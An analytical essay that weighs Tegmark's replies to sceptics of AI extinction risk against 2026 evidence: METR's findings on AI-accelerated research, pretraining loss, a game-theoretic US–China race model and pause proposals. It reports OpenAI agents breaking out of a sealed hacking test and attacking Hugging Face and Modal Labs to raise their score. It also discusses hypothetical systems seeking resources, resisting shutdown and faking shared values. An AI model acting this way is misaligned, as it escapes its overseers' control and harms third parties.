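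Later developments have weakened the sceptics' case in one respect more than Tegmark's reply did, because language models have become useful enough to speed up the research behind their successors. METR spent months investigating this at Anthropic, with access to confidential information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's findings that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the change. The investigators saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

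Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is AI research plausibly doubling the pace of overall progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

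That "if" is doing a lot of work, and so is the claim that AI caused the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research computing<sup>0.45</sup>

On this formula, a company that wants to double its progress through labour alone needs about 3.5 times as much labour. But a company whose researchers become more productive will also want to buy them more computing power for experiments. Once Tadepalli allows for that, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI caused the acceleration at all. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and before coding agents were much use. Anthropic's did the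 same in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic was late to the same one-off gain.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, describes a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces better AI. The METR findings persuaded him that the first stage of this loop is much stronger than he had believed, so he expects full automation of AI research sooner. He changed his mind less about whether progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of computing power. A twofold speed-up rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but computing power could still become a bottleneck later.

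On 22 November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line to the data and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

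This is evidence against the view that pretraining had stopped producing gains, but it is weaker evidence that AI is improving itself. According to gw, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with plenty of computing power available. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. The blog's author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data, all from OpenAI's own code.

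Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and follow instructions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported that two broader capability indexes show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss.

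The companies now treat self-improvement as a practical problem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that, given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Newport still calls self-improvement a "trope" that futurists have peddled since the 1960s. That complaint was fair when there was nothing to measure. There is now a measured speed-up, although its cause is disputed and a single doubling of the pace is far short of continued doubling.

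Kapoor and colleagues expect the effects on society to arrive more slowly in any case, since organisations take time to change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. This argument is persuasive about medicine but less reassuring about AI research, because a laboratory can start using its own new model almost immediately.

### Harm without malice

None of this matters much if superintelligence would be harmless. The essay's most important argument is Tegmark's reply to people who think so. He argues that competence combined with the wrong goals is dangerous even without malice.

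Suppose somebody builds a system to prove as many theorems as possible. It can prove more with more computers, and none if it is switched off. It therefore has reasons to gather resources and protect itself, although nobody gave it either goal. The same is true of a system built to earn money or clean up rivers. If such a system is much more capable than people, it will tend to win when its plans conflict with theirs. Humans drove the West African black rhino extinct because they had other uses for its habitat and horns, and the rhino could not have predicted what would happen to it. Tegmark imagines a superintelligence removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, but he thinks an unforeseeable side effect is much more likely.

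Tegmark answers the opposing arguments with humorous examples. He argues that someone running from a heat-seeking missile would take no comfort in hearing that AI cannot be conscious or have goals, and that an orangutan in a shrinking forest has little reason to believe that smarter creatures are kinder. The orangutan is a good answer to people who expect intelligence to bring compassion. The missile is a weaker example. It pursues a target without being conscious, but its goal is narrow, brief and set by engineers, and it does not stockpile fuel or resist being dismantled.

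The argument from competence assumes a system that consistently pursues an open-ended goal, and Tegmark does not explain where the goal or the consistency would come from. Natural selection gave animals a drive to survive. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, and they cannot specify a goal and be sure that the system has adopted it. Training might produce a system that single-mindedly pursues the wrong goal, or one that has many useful habits but no overall goal.

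Grace develops the second possibility. A system could help make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting as a person with that aim would, without looking for every conceivable route to profit. Many goals also have a short horizon. A player who cares only about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time accumulating resources, and people rarely need AI with plans for the next hundred years. Grace also does not accept that a small error in a system's values must be fatal. Image generators learned faces from examples and seldom leave out the nose, so AI might learn human values about as well. She allows for an exception, in which a system pretends to share those values until it is free to act on its own.

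Grace also doubts the lesson people draw from rhinos. Humans became powerful largely by sharing discoveries and saving them up over generations. A genius alone in the Stone Age might spend all day struggling to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project needed a hundred thousand people for several years, even with John von Neumann among them. This is a strong objection to the idea that one slightly superhuman machine could take over the world overnight. It is weaker against large numbers of AI systems, which, as she says, would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

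In one of Grace's more reassuring scenarios, written before ChatGPT, most demand was for systems that transform inputs, with little for systems that act to bring about an outcome. Companies have since built many systems that act this way. Newport notes that millions of software developers use agents based on language models every day, mostly without trouble. He also describes attacks on the AI company HuggingFace in the summer of 2026, which came out of OpenAI experiments with agents on a hacking test. OpenAI had removed restrictions on the agents and contained them poorly. Newport blames negligence and expects more "cyber mayhem" rather than catastrophe. The episode shows that a system can cause harm in the course of an assigned task, which is a small part of Tegmark's argument, but it does not show that the agents wanted to survive or had any lasting goal.

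Some critics reject the picture of AI as a rival species. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming agents. If they are right, the rhino is the wrong comparison, because people do not compete with their tools. But a tool can still be dangerous. The scientist Michael Nielsen thinks the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. He argues that people who find a rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole risk for that reason. His argument requires no assumption about AI systems' goals, and it would have strengthened Tegmark's answer to these claims.

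### A worthy successor

Tegmark disagrees with people who would welcome AI as humanity's heir. He argues that science fiction has accustomed us to conscious machines with human values, but the range of possible minds is vastly larger. In his view, a superintelligence that humanity stumbled into would probably lack both consciousness and human values, and we would see it as "an unstoppable plague".

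A machine can be dangerous without being conscious, but it is hard to see how a machine that feels nothing could be a worthy heir to humanity. A supporter of succession might answer that a mind need not resemble ours to have a life worth living, and that our own distant descendants may seem just as alien. Tegmark's point about the range of possible minds is also weaker than it looks, because developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing rather than picking minds at random. This training might give the models some of our values, or it might only teach them to imitate us.

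The evidence from 2026 does not help decide whether AI systems have experiences, because solving a mathematics problem shows only what a system can do. The uncertainty favours Tegmark, because if AI replaced humanity and turned out to feel nothing, nobody could undo the replacement.

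## The claims that nothing should or can be done

Someone can accept everything Tegmark writes about superintelligence and still think that discussing it is a distraction or that trying to stop it is pointless. The other seven dismissals he lists each take one of these positions. The easiest to answer is the claim that humanity deserves its fate. Tegmark replies that people are entitled to misanthropic views but not to doom everybody else. His reply needs little added, since the victims would include children.

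Tegmark responds to people who think superintelligence is too valuable to stop by saying that it could help humanity flourish for billions of years, provided it is aligned. A delay of a few decades is short on that timescale, although it might matter a great deal to someone who dies waiting for a cure. In a later essay, *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argued that people would lose less by waiting because "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals, could supply almost everything they want from the technology.

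### Distraction from present harms

Tegmark lists about a dozen other harms and doesn't belittle them. But he writes that refusing to discuss extinction because it distracts from them is like refusing to discuss an incoming asteroid because it distracts from climate change. He argues that the other risks will stop mattering if superintelligence kills everyone.

That is a good reason to discuss extinction if the risk is real, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Critics worry that attention is limited, and that talk of extinction draws it away from people AI is already harming. This is a factual claim, and Tegmark offers no evidence for or against it.

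Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have since tested part of it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated various outcomes, including how likely each was and how much it would matter.

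The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but had no consistent effect on worry about present harms. In February, people who had read the headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In May, those who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would have predicted, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The drop did not recur in the larger June sample, where participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

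This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or lost jobs, though years of coverage might. Participants could also worry about all these risks at once, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose which to fund. The experiments did not measure whether talk of extinction affects funding, political agendas or the attention of regulators.

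The evidence on those questions consists of arguments and examples, not experiments. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the complaint into four supposed effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives, corporate messaging about the future, and laws aimed at future systems. For each, they ask whether it happens, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. For example, investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than extinction talk. On legislation, they point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

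They conclude that the complaint is largely unsupported but accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. Their examples show that politicians can attend to both kinds of risk, but not what those politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the authors works for Tegmark's institute. The critics may still be right about money and regulation, but they have the burden of proof.

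### Precautions the industry never agreed to

Tegmark answers people who think the industry has taken enough care with a list of four things not to do with powerful AI:

- Don't teach it to code, because that makes recursive self-improvement easier.
- Don't connect it to the internet, where it could learn to manipulate people or gain power.
- Don't give it a public API, an interface that lets outsiders build it into their own software.
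- Don't start an arms race, because that rewards speed over safety.

Companies had done all four by April 2023, and he concludes that the industry cannot regulate itself.

Tegmark presents the list as "conventional past wisdom" but cites nobody, and he points to no law, treaty or industry code containing these rules. His statement that companies violated them is therefore misleading. The rules also have drawbacks he does not mention. A model without an API is harder for outside researchers to test, and one that cannot code is much less useful. The list better supports the weaker claim that companies under commercial pressure took steps that add to the danger he describes, and that nobody outside stopped them.

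By 2026 they had gone much further on all four counts, and AI was speeding up the research behind its own successors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gave more detail of the July attack on Hugging Face. To raise their score, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed test system, got online, and hacked Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face. Tegmark's rule about the internet depends on developers being able to keep a system offline, which OpenAI had meant to do here, but its containment failed.

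Several American states have passed laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models), so self-regulation is no longer the only check on AI companies. But the lead lawmakers behind three of those laws do not think they are sufficient. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the labs to agree on a framework for pacing development, because they believed such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

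### The race with China

The loudest objection to a pause that Tegmark hears is "But China!" He doubts that six months would change the outcome of the race, which he calls a "suicide race" that only the superintelligence would win. *The Hopium Wars* defines a suicide race as one in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line, unlike an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser.

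This claim is about payoffs, so a simple game can show what conditions it requires. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race or pause. A country that builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it gains 10 points, and its rival loses 10. If the winner loses control, both countries lose 100. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, and if both pause, neither gains or loses points. The table gives the average American result for three probabilities that the winner loses control. China's results are the same with the roles reversed.

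| United States | China | 5% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Pauses | 4.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Pauses | Races | −14.5 | −19 | −28 |
| Races | Races | −5 | −10 | −20 |

At a 5% risk, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. China reasons the same way, so both race and end up with −5, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get by both pausing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At 10% or 20%, each country would rather pause if the other pauses, but still prefers to race if the other races. A joint pause and a joint race are then both stable, and which one happens depends on whether the countries trust each other. With these payoffs, the change happens at a risk of about 9%.

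A joint pause therefore requires both governments to take loss of control seriously. If China puts the risk at 5%, it will race whatever the United States does, and the United States should then race too, even if it puts the risk at 20%. Each side also needs some way to check on the other, though a government that fears the technology more can accept weaker verification. If the United States puts the risk at 10%, it should pause only if it thinks the chance of China secretly racing is below 10%. If it puts the risk at 20%, it can tolerate a chance of up to 60%.

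The points are invented, but more elaborate models have a similar structure. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and vary how far ahead one country is. Close rivals who fear each other more than they fear catastrophe will both race. A clear leader may prefer to pause, but the country behind may then see its chance to catch up. If both sides fear catastrophe enough, a moratorium serves their own interests, although the authors concede that there currently seems to be limited room for one. Their 15% comes partly from the AI Impacts surveys, so it is no firmer than Tegmark's 10%. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute.

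Other theorists are more pessimistic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which countries race even though they expect to end up worse off, because they fear a rival will get there first. On this account, voluntary pauses are unlikely to help because they leave the payoffs unchanged. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that security depends on relative capability, so whoever pauses alone becomes less secure immediately, while the danger from misalignment comes later. Both arguments are strong objections to relying on goodwill, but they are weaker against a treaty with inspections and penalties, which would change the payoffs.

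Tegmark wrote *The Hopium Wars* against a strategy that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the "entente". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and use its lead to gain military superiority. It would then share the benefits with countries that supported it. Tegmark replies that the strategy virtually guarantees that China will race too, and he thinks AGI will probably arrive before anybody can control it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

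One reader of Tegmark's essay thought the real disagreement was whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. In the game above, suppose that losing the race is as bad as extinction and takes away 100 points instead of 10. At a 20% risk of losing control, the United States should now pause only if it thinks the chance that China will cheat is below about 21%. Two people can therefore agree about the risk from AI but disagree about a pause because one is more afraid of China.

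Tegmark's alternative is for each government to restrict AGI for its own protection, as it restricts unsafe drugs, while companies go "full steam ahead" with tool AI. He told Semafor in September 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party was terrified of a company building superintelligence and overthrowing it. If every government felt that way, a pause would need much less trust. But governments would have to be nearly certain that winning the race meant losing control, and few people who worry about AI are that certain.

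### Silence, then 150 million views

Tegmark complained in 2023 that fear of regulation and funding cuts kept people quiet about superintelligence. He mentioned a statement by past and present presidents of the largest AI society that covered a long list of risks but left this one out. His complaint was soon outdated, as the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI the next month. In November 2025, however, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote that messages about existential risk had still not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rose more when people heard about jobs and mental health.

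On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, backed him, putting the risk at more than 10%. Another colleague, Samuel Marks, said senior employees were generally the most concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

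*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Coxon's post passed 150 million views within two days. A Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence.

Coxon had said little new. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares his post with a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. Between the two posts, Americans had turned against data centres, with 77% of respondents in one poll worried about electricity prices. If this is what gave Coxon his audience, concern about present harms helped the extinction warning to spread, which is nearly the opposite of the distraction claim. Lichtenberg also describes an "availability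 cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he is right.

Many people suspected the warnings were marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still advertise the product, because people will assume that a technology capable of ending civilisation can also handle their email. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball also blames journalists, writing that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that interviewers hardly questioned where the claims came from.

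Coxon answered in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That rules out a financial motive for him, but not for colleagues who stayed. Still, admitting that you have no plan for controlling your product is an unusual way to market it, and a warning can be true even if it helps a company's share price. Ball's complaint is harder to dismiss, because the surveys had already shown that working on AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects.

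These events also count against Tegmark's explanation of the silence. Employees of the companies with the most to lose from regulation gave the loudest warnings, and some of those companies were asking for regulation. By September 2026, the broad conversation he wanted had begun, but the labs were still racing.

### Is it inevitable?

Tegmark's last answer is that not trying is the surest way to fail. This is true, but it is no reason to think that trying will work, and the first attempt failed, since no lab paused in 2023. In Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, an interview for Semafor six months after the letter, Tegmark said he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He said his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and that he was overwhelmed by how well the letter had achieved this.

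He may well have meant this all along, since most of the early signatories the MIT students reached had not expected a pause either. But he is still conceding the point to critics who had called the demand unrealistic. The technology investor Reid Hoffman told Axios for *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that the organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

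In the Semafor interview, Tegmark compared talk of inevitability to psychological warfare, which works by convincing a country that it has already lost. Some of his opponents share this objection. The AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with the present harms of AI, objects to stories that make the industry's current path look inevitable, and it blames companies' constant claims that AGI is near.

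Proposals to slow down have continued since the pause letter. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, to be lifted only with scientific agreement and public support. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted the ability to slow down later, not a slowdown now. They asked for much less than the pause letter did, but this request came from people inside the labs.

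OpenAI had by then paused its model training for a while. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach, a security failure of OpenAI's own, had forced the pause, and that the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, whose entente strategy Tegmark had attacked, proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had gone further in September with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the act would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced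 development. The bill has not become law.

These proposals followed large gains in capability and an alarming breach, so Tegmark's essay need not have prompted them. They do show that companies and legislators now seriously consider slowing down, which makes "inevitable" a poor description. But an American law would bind only one of the two players in the table above. If China kept racing, the United States would be in the worst of the four positions, so the word "international" in the employees' letter is very important.
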